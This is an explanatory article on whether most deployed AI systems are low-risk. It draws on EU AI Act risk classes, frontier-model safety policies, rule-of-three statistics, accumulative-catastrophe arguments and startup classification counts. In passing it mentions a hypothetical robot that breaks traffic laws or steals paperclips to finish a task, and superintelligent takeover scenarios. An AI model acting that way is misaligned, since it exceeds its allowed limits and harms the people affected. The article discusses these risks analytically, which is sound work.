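# Do most deployed AI systems carry little or no risk?

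## The claim and the terms it uses

Many ordinary products use artificial intelligence (AI). Email services use it to catch spam, online shops to suggest purchases, banks to score loan applications and employers to sort CVs, and hundreds of millions of people type questions to chatbots every week. These products differ widely in the harm they can do. Regulators and writers on AI commonly hold that most of them can do hardly any harm, and that rules and attention should therefore focus on the few others.

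The view rests on the claim that most AI systems in use are low-risk. This is a claim about the number of low-risk systems, and it does not imply a second claim, that the total risk from today's AI is low. A few systems could account for most of the risk (concentrated risk). A product could also pose little risk to each user but still hurt many people because so many use it (aggregate harm). Both claims concern deployed systems, meaning products and tools in use, not those still in a laboratory or a pilot.

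### Two forms of the claim

The regulatory form of the claim is most explicit in Europe, where the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets no rules for most of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes on its *AI Act* page that "most AI systems pose limited to no risk". An older version of the page, *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that the "vast majority" of AI systems used in the EU belong to the class for which the Act has no rules. The Commission's examples are spam filters and video games that use AI. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, uses nearly the same wording on its page *Risk levels*: "The vast majority of AI applications do not present particular risks." It adds personalised product suggestions and customer service chatbots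 to the examples.

These sentences sound alike but make different claims. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, goes furthest. Its *Artificial intelligence act* page makes a claim about harm, that "Most AI systems do not pose risks." The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, which answers common questions, is more careful and says only that companies can develop and use the majority of AI systems under existing legislation, without additional legal obligations. That can be true of a system that does some harm, since data protection, consumer and other existing laws still apply. The German agency's page and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) both refer to a "vast majority" without giving a figure, though researchers who classified real products by risk have since produced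 some. The US federal government makes a similar distinction for its own agencies, using the label "high-impact" for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people.

Among people who worry about AI disasters, a different version of the claim is that ordinary AI cannot cause a catastrophe, so concern should focus on the most capable models. *Current AI models seem sufficient for low risk beneficial AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong written when ChatGPT was new, is an early example. It argues that existing models were unlikely to take over the world, that they mostly did as they were told, and that even researchers who expected powerful AI very soon did not seem to see them as a threat to human existence. The post also lists other dangers, including help for malicious users and a flood of misinformation, but its author expected the benefits to be far larger.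 The post is labelled as opinion and offers no measurements. It is also dated, because the models that existed then were much weaker than those of December 2026.

Some AI companies have built the same idea into policy. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, aimed the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The policy set out safety levels modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The lowest level was for systems with "no meaningful catastrophic risk", such as a language model from 2018 or an AI that only plays chess. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises reports that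 quantify risk across all its deployed models, but the policy still focuses on the most advanced ones. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for such models in 2025.

Both forms of the claim hold that most AI is harmless, but they differ on which systems are the exceptions. European law classes a program that scores loan applications as high-risk, because a wrong score can deprive someone of a home. The same program hardly counts as a risk under Anthropic's 2023 definition, because no plausible series of bad loan decisions would amount to large-scale devastation. For a chatbot built on one of the most capable models, European law's requirements for the product itself are little more than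 that its maker tell people they are talking to a machine. But the underlying model is what writers on catastrophic risk worry about.

### Narrow, general-purpose and frontier AI

Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a model or system designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or summarising a scientific paper, and developers can build many separate products on top of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

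Many writers call narrow AI "weak AI", which is the sense meant here. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase earlier, in 1980, for the view that computer programs are useful tools for studying the mind, as opposed to the "strong" view that a suitable program would itself have a mind.

A model is also different from a system. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, a finished product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers will often build it on another company's model, so that one model underlies two products with quite different users and ways of failing.

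How narrow a system is doesn't determine how risky it is. The loan-scoring program is as narrow as the spam filter but can do more harm. Research on frontier models also doesn't imply that other systems are harmless. Bengio and colleagues confined their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. They present this as a division of labour with other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

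### Risk of what, and to whom

Risk, in the AI Act and in most technical writing, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. To compare products with very different numbers of users one needs a third quantity, the number of people affected. Multiplying the three gives expected harm:

expected harm = probability of harm per person × severity × number of people

Facial recognition shows why a claim of "low risk" must specify the risk and who bears it. A phone with face unlock compares the face in front of it with one stored face. When it fails, the owner usually tries again. The European Commission leaves this use unregulated because it considers that the use poses no significant risk to fundamental rights. A camera system that looks for wanted people in a crowd relies on the same kind of matching, but the Commission warns that even a 0.1 percent error rate can matter a great deal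 in that use, for example at train stations.

Suppose 100,000 innocent people pass through a station in a day and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. The risk of a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense is nil. The risk to one passenger on one journey is 1 in 1,000, which many people would call low. For the passengers taken together, the expected harm is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 false suspicions a day. The severity of each depends on what the police do next. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also an average, and the errors may fall far more on some groups than on others, because accuracy varies with the camera, the light, and a person's age, gender and ethnicity. The company that sold the cameras may face no risk of suspicion.

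### The four classes of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies the principle of proportionality, under which a rule's burden should match the risk it reduces. It sorts AI systems into four classes. The dates below come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026 after lawmakers postponed part of the law.

| Class | A product or use in it | Main rule | Rule applies |
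|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring of citizens | Ban | Since February 2025 |
| High risk | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters | Checks before sale, human oversight, registration | From December 2027 |
| Limited risk, or transparency class | Chatbot | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filter | None | Not applicable |

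A system is classed as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product already under safety law, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside check. The rules for this second group start only in August 2028. As of December 2026, the main obligations for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

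A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider makes the assessment and national authorities supervise it. Nobody has to count injuries or wrongful refusals first. A program that reads letters and sorts them into piles is minimal-risk if its provider sells it for customer complaints but high-risk if the provider sells it for job applications, even if it makes the same mistakes in both uses. Misuse, even when foreseeable, is by definition outside the intended purpose.

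Lawmakers chose uses for the list in which a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a benefit or their liberty, and the Commission reviews the list every year. But a class is a judgement about a type of use, and lawmakers can change it while the product stays the same. For example, the Act's original bans did not name apps that produce fake nude images of real people, which would have fallen into the transparency class as image generators. A 2026 amendment moved them to the top class, with effect from December 2026.

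General-purpose products fit the scheme badly. Under the European Commission's draft, an assistant would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. On that reading, some of the most popular AI products could move into a higher risk class because of how their providers describe them.

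The Act's four risk classes do not include the general-purpose models that AI systems are built on. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risks", such as help with a chemical or biological attack, if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a computer's basic calculations. The European Commission can lift the presumption for a model that is not among the most advanced, and can add models below the threshold. The Commission's statement that the vast majority of AI systems are minimal-risk therefore covers the products that companies build on frontier models, but not the models themselves.

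The official statements do not quite agree on which of the four classes most systems fall into. The Commission puts the vast majority of systems in the minimal-risk class. The Bundesnetzagentur puts the majority of commercial AI applications one step higher, in the transparency class, along with chatbots and generators of text and images. The "vast majority" that it describes as having no particular risks includes both classes. The difference may arise because the Commission is describing all systems and the Bundesnetzagentur only commercial ones. Percentages of "low-risk" AI are comparable only if they all include the transparency class or all exclude it.

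### What to count

Any count of AI systems depends on how the term is defined, and sources differ on whether it covers all chess programs. Bengio and colleagues use chess to illustrate narrow AI, and Anthropic used it to illustrate the absence of catastrophic risk. But the European Commission's definition of AI excludes chess programs that search through possible moves and score positions by fixed rules without having learned from data. It also excludes ordinary spreadsheets and tools that forecast a shop's sales from a past average. Leaving out so many harmless tools makes the minimal-risk share smaller than it would otherwise be. However, the exclusion depends on how a program works, so it also covers a benefits calculator that follows only rules written by officials, regardless of its effect on claimants.

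The share of high-risk AI also depends on whether we count systems or companies. Suppose ten companies each sell ten AI systems, and exactly one of each company's systems is high-risk. Then 10 percent of the systems are high-risk, but 100 percent of the companies sell a high-risk system.

Counting by users gives yet another result. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and a handful of products serve most of them. In a register of systems, each of those products counts as one entry, the same as a tool that a single town hall uses to sort its post. If one product had 700 million users and 99 others had a thousand each, it would make up 1 percent of the systems and more than 99.9 percent of the use.

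Harms are the hardest unit to count, and the closest to what people mean when they ask whether AI is dangerous. Counting them requires records of incidents, meaning events where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. An incident can be recorded only if someone notices it, and a wrongly rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

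## The reasoning: how most systems can be safe while total risk is large

Nobody has a full count of the harm that AI systems do, so the case for concentrating on a few of them rests largely on reasoning. It runs as follows:

1. Most AI systems in use do minor tasks, such as filtering spam or suggesting products.
2. When such a system makes an error, the harm is small and someone can undo it.
3. Severe harm needs either a high-stakes use, such as deciding who gets a benefit, or a highly capable model.
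4. Inspectors, researchers and money for scrutiny are scarce.
5. Scrutiny should therefore go to the few systems that have a high-stakes use or a highly capable model.

Two well-known failures are examples of small, reversible errors. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved wildly in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes both cases and adds that fortunately neither use was highly consequential. The harm stayed small because of what people were using the products for, not because the general-purpose models behind them lacked capability.

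The idea that a catastrophe needs a highly capable model comes from philosophers who study threats to human survival. One of them, Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made popular, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the conventional view and notes that some writers extend it to machines with extreme abilities in a single field. On this view, systems like spam filters could not together cause a catastrophe, however many there were.

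The LessWrong post from ChatGPT's first months called for less worry about ordinary systems. Its author also wanted people to encourage the careful deployment of existing models, partly because success with small models might draw companies away from larger, riskier ones. The author admitted that this success might also attract investment to the larger models, and did not know which effect was stronger.

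The argument also assumes, although the list doesn't include it, that an hour of scrutiny removes roughly the same proportion of the harm wherever inspectors spend it. Without this assumption, the earlier steps about where harm occurs don't establish the conclusion about where scrutiny does the most good.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems in use. The figures below are invented, and a unit of harm can be any fixed amount.

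| Systems | Harm per system each year | Harm of the whole group each year | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 minor systems | 1 | 950 | 1.7% |
| 45 serious systems | 100 | 4,500 | 8.1% |
| 5 very dangerous systems | 10,000 | 50,000 | 90.2% |
| All 1,000 | | 55,450 | 100% |

The minor systems make up 95 percent of systems and cause 1.7 percent of the harm. Suppose that inspectors have time for 50 checks, and that each check halves the harm from one system. They would prevent by far the most harm by checking the 50 worst systems, which would prevent 27,250 units a year. Checking 50 systems at random would prevent about 1,400 on average, and checking 50 minor systems would prevent 25.

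But we can't tell from the same figures whether the total is small, because the percentages don't depend on how much harm a unit represents. If a unit is an hour of someone's lost time, the country loses 55,450 hours a year, roughly what 30 full-time employees work. If a unit is a death, its AI systems kill 55,450 people a year, more than died on American roads in 2013.

The share of low-risk systems can also grow without a country getting safer. Suppose companies release another 9,000 minor systems. The low-risk share rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, but total harm also rises, from 55,450 to 64,450 units.

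The example also assumes that inspectors know which group each system belongs in. If just one of the 950 "minor" systems really belongs with the worst five, the harm from the supposedly safe group rises more than elevenfold, from 950 units to 10,949. The case for ignoring the minor systems therefore depends on classifying them correctly, and under the EU's AI Act the companies that sell the systems make the first judgement.

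### What a clean record shows

A benefits program might cause 10,000 units of harm every year. Another system might cause no harm in most years but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that causes 10 million units of harm. Both have the same expected harm per year, because 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000.

If the five most dangerous systems are all of the second kind, there is a 95 percent chance that none has a disaster in ten years. If none does, a ranking of the 1,000 systems by the harm they had actually done would put these five at the bottom, below the spam filters.

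Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a clean record can prove. Let p be the probability of a disaster in one trial, where a trial might be a year of operation, a mile of driving or an answer from a chatbot. If the trials are independent, the probability of no disaster in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The rule finds the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

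(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A clean record is good evidence against any rate above 3/n, but it doesn't rule out any lower rate, including zero.

If the five dangerous systems run for ten years without a disaster, that counts as 50 trials, and the rate could still be as high as 3/50, or about 6 percent a year. That is 60 times the true rate in the example. The five systems would have to run for 600 years without a disaster to bring this upper limit down to the true rate.

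Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of medical studies, recommends asking two questions when someone reports that a drug was safe: how thoroughly did the researchers look for harm, and how many patients did they study for how long? The rule can also overstate risk. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. This is because 3/n is an upper limit, which is high in a small study even if the product is harmless.

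The best-known calculation for AI is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

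Common harms are much easier to rule out. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to test the rates of injuries and crashes. So a good record can be strong evidence that a product rarely does everyday harm, yet tell us almost nothing about disasters. The evidence can also arrive eventually. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) described self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

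Chatbots have far more users than self-driving cars, so the gap between the amount of testing and the amount of use is wider. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use answer billions a day. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million questions. A test of 1,000 questions will almost certainly find nothing, but a product that answers a billion questions a day will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

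Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give the dangerous answer to each question in a small test, rather than only recording whether it passes or fails. This probability may be tiny but above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, predicts a roughly straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed them. They extend that line to questions rarer than any in the test.

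When 900 questions were used to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are much more useful than a clean test record alone. However, the method works only for behaviours that someone has thought to look for, and it assumes that people will ask the same kinds of question in real use as in the test. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test, while going from a thousand questions to a billion is a million-fold increase.

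Safety engineers disagree about how much weight the rule of three deserves. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on one of their mailing lists, a contributor objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and that a clean record should add to the confidence those precautions already justify. Another contributor gives a reason to trust clean records even less. Every software update, perhaps every week, produces a different system, so past experience may no longer apply. Both points apply to AI in general. A spam filter can do little except move emails, which is a good reason, apart from its record, to think it will never cause a disaster. Such reasons are harder to find for a general-purpose model that its developer keeps changing.

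### Unreliable AI with many users

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus disputes the premise that severe harm needs a high-stakes use or a highly capable model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the board.) Marcus was writing when GPT-4 was new and did not think language models would lead to superintelligence. He worried about "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed. "You don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems," Marcus wrote. He argued that power matters most and often depends on access, so even a fool could destroy the world if given the nuclear codes.

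Language models were gaining more access to the outside world at the time. Marcus pointed to Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software. He also cited a warning by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals could use such models for fraud and terrorism. He declined to give a serious estimate of the probability of the worst outcomes and said only that it was above zero.

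A defender of the argument can accept most of this by counting access among the things that make a system dangerous. A chatbot that can send payments and delete files would then no longer count as minor. However, the list of dangerous systems would never be final. A regulator can read a product's intended use in its sales material and estimate a model's capability from tests, but access changes whenever a customer connects the product to a mailbox or a bank account.

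Narayanan and Kapoor reply more directly in their essay that organisations do not give important work to software that has failed at unimportant work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before it controls a factory. This is plausible for hospitals and airlines, which have regulators and a lot to lose, but less so for individuals and small firms. Reliability also remains a weak point. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers of AI agents measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. The best models of late 2026 are better than "mediocre", but even a system that performs very well on average can fail unpredictably.

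Marcus also rejects the demand to rank dangers. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but nobody concludes that doctors should ignore sepsis or that governments should repeal seatbelt laws. But when inspectors are scarce, someone has to decide what they check first. Still, the seatbelt example shows that the assumption about scrutiny is weak. Seatbelt laws are worth having because they cost little for the lives they save, wherever car accidents rank among causes of death.

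In the invented example, suppose that all 950 minor systems share one component, and that a single fix, which takes as much work as one inspection, halves the harm from all of them. The fix prevents 475 units of harm, while inspecting one of the 45 serious systems prevents only 50. Since the aim is to prevent the most harm for the effort, the best plan is to inspect the five worst systems, then fix the shared component, and then inspect the 45 serious systems. Concentrating on the most harmful systems is a good rule of thumb, but here it would delay the shared fix for too long.

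### Small harms that interact

In the example, the total harm is the sum of the harm from each system. Kasirzadeh argues that this may be wrong, because small harms can interact. Kasirzadeh contrasts the conventional "decisive" catastrophe, in which one very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust over the years, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change works in a similar way, since no single car journey or power station causes it.

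A local fault or abuse disturbs one part of society, and the disturbance spreads through connections to other parts, as when one failed power station overloads its neighbours. Feedback then makes the disturbance larger, for example when one AI system takes another's error as input and passes on a worse one. Once the disturbance passes a certain threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which no single AI application is an immediate threat to human existence. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals have turned household devices, including fridges and mirrors, into networks for attacking infrastructure. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.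 Markets crash, riots follow, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A variation on the invented example shows why interactions between systems could matter. The 950 minor systems form 450,775 possible pairs. If each pair together caused an extra tenth of a unit of harm a year, the total would be about 45,000 units, nearly as much as the five worst systems cause. Checking the systems one at a time would never reveal this harm. But the tenth of a unit is made up, and nobody has measured the real figure. Most pairs of AI systems, such as a spam filter and a chess app in different countries, presumably have no effect on each other.

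Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it doesn't establish that a collapse would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength of the theory because it directs attention to early warning signs. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies to watch for these signs, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system, alongside continued central oversight of the most advanced AI. Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still have to build and test the models that would show where the thresholds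 are.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that accumulated harms such as growing inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of a free press are extremely serious. If AI develops as they expect, they consider these harms far more important than sudden catastrophes, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten human existence. They also observe that Kasirzadeh's story still depends heavily on people with bad intentions, such as cyberattackers, whereas they are concerned with companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. This matters for the premise that minor systems do little harm, because a story in which criminals use AI to attack power grids is mainly about high-stakes uses, and the hacked fridges are the only minor systems in it.

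Narrow systems might also do lasting damage, for example by changing who holds power. A dictator who can automate surveillance and propaganda needs fewer loyal people to stay in control. A program built only to persuade could target one politician at a crucial moment. If a single system ran a country's electricity grid, one bug could black out the whole country. None of these systems would need general intelligence or goals of its own.

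Most of these cases fit the argument, because running a grid or policing dissent is a high-stakes use even when the software is narrow. Ordinary caution may also deal with them, since few people would trust a single program with a whole grid, but its record is mixed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast, but adding safeguards after an accident is acceptable only if the accident is survivable.

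### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology, as electricity and the internet are. They expect its effects to be very large but to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Their evidence includes about 50 uses in which people act on software's predictions of how individuals will behave, such as assessing criminals or insurance customers. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because complex models are hard to check before use.

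They support part of the case for concentrating on a few systems. They favor regulating how people use AI more than how companies develop it, and they want strict rules where the consequences are serious. But they doubt that lawmakers can find dangerous uses by listing sensitive fields. In insurance or hiring, one program may make decisions about people while another only turns scanned pages into text. They think the risk may differ far more between two such tasks than between fields.

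They disagree more deeply with those who would concentrate on the most capable models. They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. A model writing a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, so the better defences are spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would also create single points of failure, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

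"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep functioning. Measures to build it include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, better defences for computer networks, and support for a free press. The paper considers most of these useful whatever happens with AI. It acknowledges that some others, such as releasing powerful models openly so that defenders have them too, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

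They also decline to estimate the total risk by multiplying probabilities by harms. An insurer can price car insurance using data from millions of past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. If this is right, nobody can fill in the bottom row of the invented table for the rarest and worst outcomes. This weakens claims that the total risk is low as much as claims that it is high.

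Slow change reassures them less about deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson summarised their view as saying that AI's effects will probably fit "inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology". He accepted this for jobs but not for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their reply, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and says the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, because many are poorly defended. They still oppose restricting access to AI as the main defence, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

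Resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and software firms to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at this. A rule for a handful of AI companies is much easier to write and enforce. If the reason to concentrate on a few systems is that scrutiny is scarce, defending everyone at once may seem to take the most resources of any option. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that regulating only a few companies is brittle, because one technical advance that makes powerful models cheap to train would undo it.

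Some critics reject the premise that AI will resemble earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and argues that superintelligent AI could change the world far more than earlier technologies did. If so, those technologies are a poor guide to how fast harm could arrive or whether society would have time to adapt.

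In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, now with Rishi Bommasani, took this possibility more seriously than in the 2025 essay. They announced a research organisation, STABL, and placed it between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and the other wants to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think human institutions will determine how soon its effects appear. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central", with work on the models' own behaviour as one part of a larger set of protections.

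The 2025 essay dismissed scenarios of sudden, explosive progress. The new one treats whether AI will automate AI research as something to measure, and the group plans regular tests with long, open-ended projects. In its first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' research papers.

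## Studies that sort AI products by legal risk class

People who argue for concentrating on a few systems assume that most AI in use does minor tasks. Researchers can test this assumption by sorting a list of real products into the EU AI Act's risk classes. Only a few have tried, and the share they classed as high-risk ranges from a small minority to a large majority, mostly because they counted different things.

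### Where the estimate of 5 to 15 percent came from

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its *Impact Assessment* (2021) forecast that the rules for high-risk systems would cover "no more than 5% to 15% of all applications". Later studies set out to test this figure.

The officials needed this number to scale down a cost estimate. They had calculated what the rules would cost if every AI application in the EU had to follow them, and they wanted the cost for high-risk applications only. They admitted that a precise estimate was impossible because lawmakers had not yet decided which uses would be on the high-risk list. They chose 5 to 15 percent because the class was meant for "exceptional circumstances". They therefore based the range on how narrow they wanted the class to be, without counting any applications. A page later they dropped the "no more than" and wrote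 that an estimated 5 to 15 percent of AI applications are high-risk.

The officials looked at real uses of AI to draft the list of high-risk uses. They started from 132 examples in a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and added suggestions from the European Parliament and a public consultation. They then applied ten criteria, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether people could opt out, whether the outcome was reversible, and whether the use had already caused harm or serious concern. The 132 examples were not a sample of the AI on the market, so even a full tally would not have shown what share of AI is high-risk.

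Some uses stayed off the list for reasons other than low risk. The officials left out automated share trading because another EU regulation already covers it. They left out tax and brokering software because they thought existing law was sufficient and saw too little evidence of harm. They also acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was generally scarce because nobody was systematically collecting it.

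The European Parliament wanted to start with a list of risky sectors, such as health care, transport and banking. The Commission's officials disagreed, because a program that manages documents can be low-risk even in a court. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), the consultants who supplied the Commission's cost figures, had reached a similar view in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They reviewed the evidence on AI and fundamental rights and concluded that the risks depend heavily on the context and the specific use.

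The range of 5 to 15 percent also doesn't fit the law that passed in 2024, which differs from the one the officials had in mind. The final high-risk list includes systems meant to influence elections, which the officials had expected other laws to cover. The final definition of AI also seems narrower. In 2021 the officials counted programs that follow hand-written rules as AI and believed most AI systems in use were of this kind, but the Commission's later guidance excludes many such programs. If most of the excluded programs are harmless, leaving them out raises the high-risk share of the systems that remain.

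### An early count of 106 systems

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, made an early attempt at a count while lawmakers were still negotiating. For appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), its staff took 106 examples of AI from a public library and compared each with the drafts of the law. They judged 19 systems (18 percent) to be high-risk and 44 (42 percent) to be low-risk. One was possibly illegal. They could not decide about the other 42, or 40 percent, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18 to 58 percent.

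The library had between 8 and 14 examples for each of ten business functions, such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. This mix had a large effect on the high-risk share. Nine of the ten human resources tools were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 marketing tools. Without the human resources tools, the share would have been 10 of 96 systems, or about 10 percent, in the middle of the Commission's range.

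Many cases were unclear because of how the drafts were worded. For example, the law treats some AI as high-risk if police use it or someone else uses it on their behalf. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether software that does this for a bank works "on behalf of" the authorities. It classed seven of the ten accounting and finance tools as unclear. In discussions with appliedAI, the EU institutions suggested that most unclear cases could be low-risk. appliedAI thought that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe.

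The study is now mainly of historical interest because the final law changed the rules it applied. It also had no separate transparency class, so a chatbot that only had to disclose that it was a machine counted as low-risk. Its 42 percent figure for low-risk systems is therefore not comparable with later figures for minimal-risk systems.

### A count of 628 German startups

The largest count under the final law is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, published in 2026. It covers 628 German AI startups and their 2,451 uses of AI. The startups came from a directory the institute maintains. Companies can apply to join, or investors and technology firms can nominate them. Listed companies must be based in Germany, have at least two full-time staff, and either have AI at their core or use it significantly.

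The researchers classified the startups in four steps:

1. An OpenAI model with web search looked up each startup and described its uses of AI, including their purpose, their sector and their effect on individuals.
2. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each assigned every use to a class. They followed instructions that lawyers and AI specialists had written. The most common answer won, and in a tie the lower class won.
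3. Two experienced reviewers checked the answers and overruled those they thought wrong.
4. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use.

The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, which left 559. The institute also reported separate results for 111 startups that build generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

| Class | Startups | Share of all 559 | Share of the 111 generative AI startups |
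|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 142 | 25.4% | 12.6% |
| Transparency class | 147 | 26.3% | 59.5% |
| Minimal risk | 270 | 48.3% | 27.9% |

None of the startups had a use that the Act bans, but companies are unlikely to advertise illegal products on their websites.

About three quarters of the startups had no high-risk use, which supports the claim that most AI is low-risk if "low-risk" includes the transparency class. But slightly under half were in the minimal-risk class, too few to support the Commission's stronger statement that the "vast majority" of systems belong to it. The minimal-risk share will shrink if chatbots and text generators continue to replace older kinds of software, because more products will have to disclose that they are AI. Nearly one in three German AI startups were building generative AI by 2025, and the number doing so had risen by 130 percent in a year.

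Generative AI startups were half as likely to be high-risk as the group as a whole. Of the 448 other startups, 128 (28.6 percent) were high-risk. They more often build the kinds of narrow systems the law's list was written for, such as software for medical devices or vehicles.

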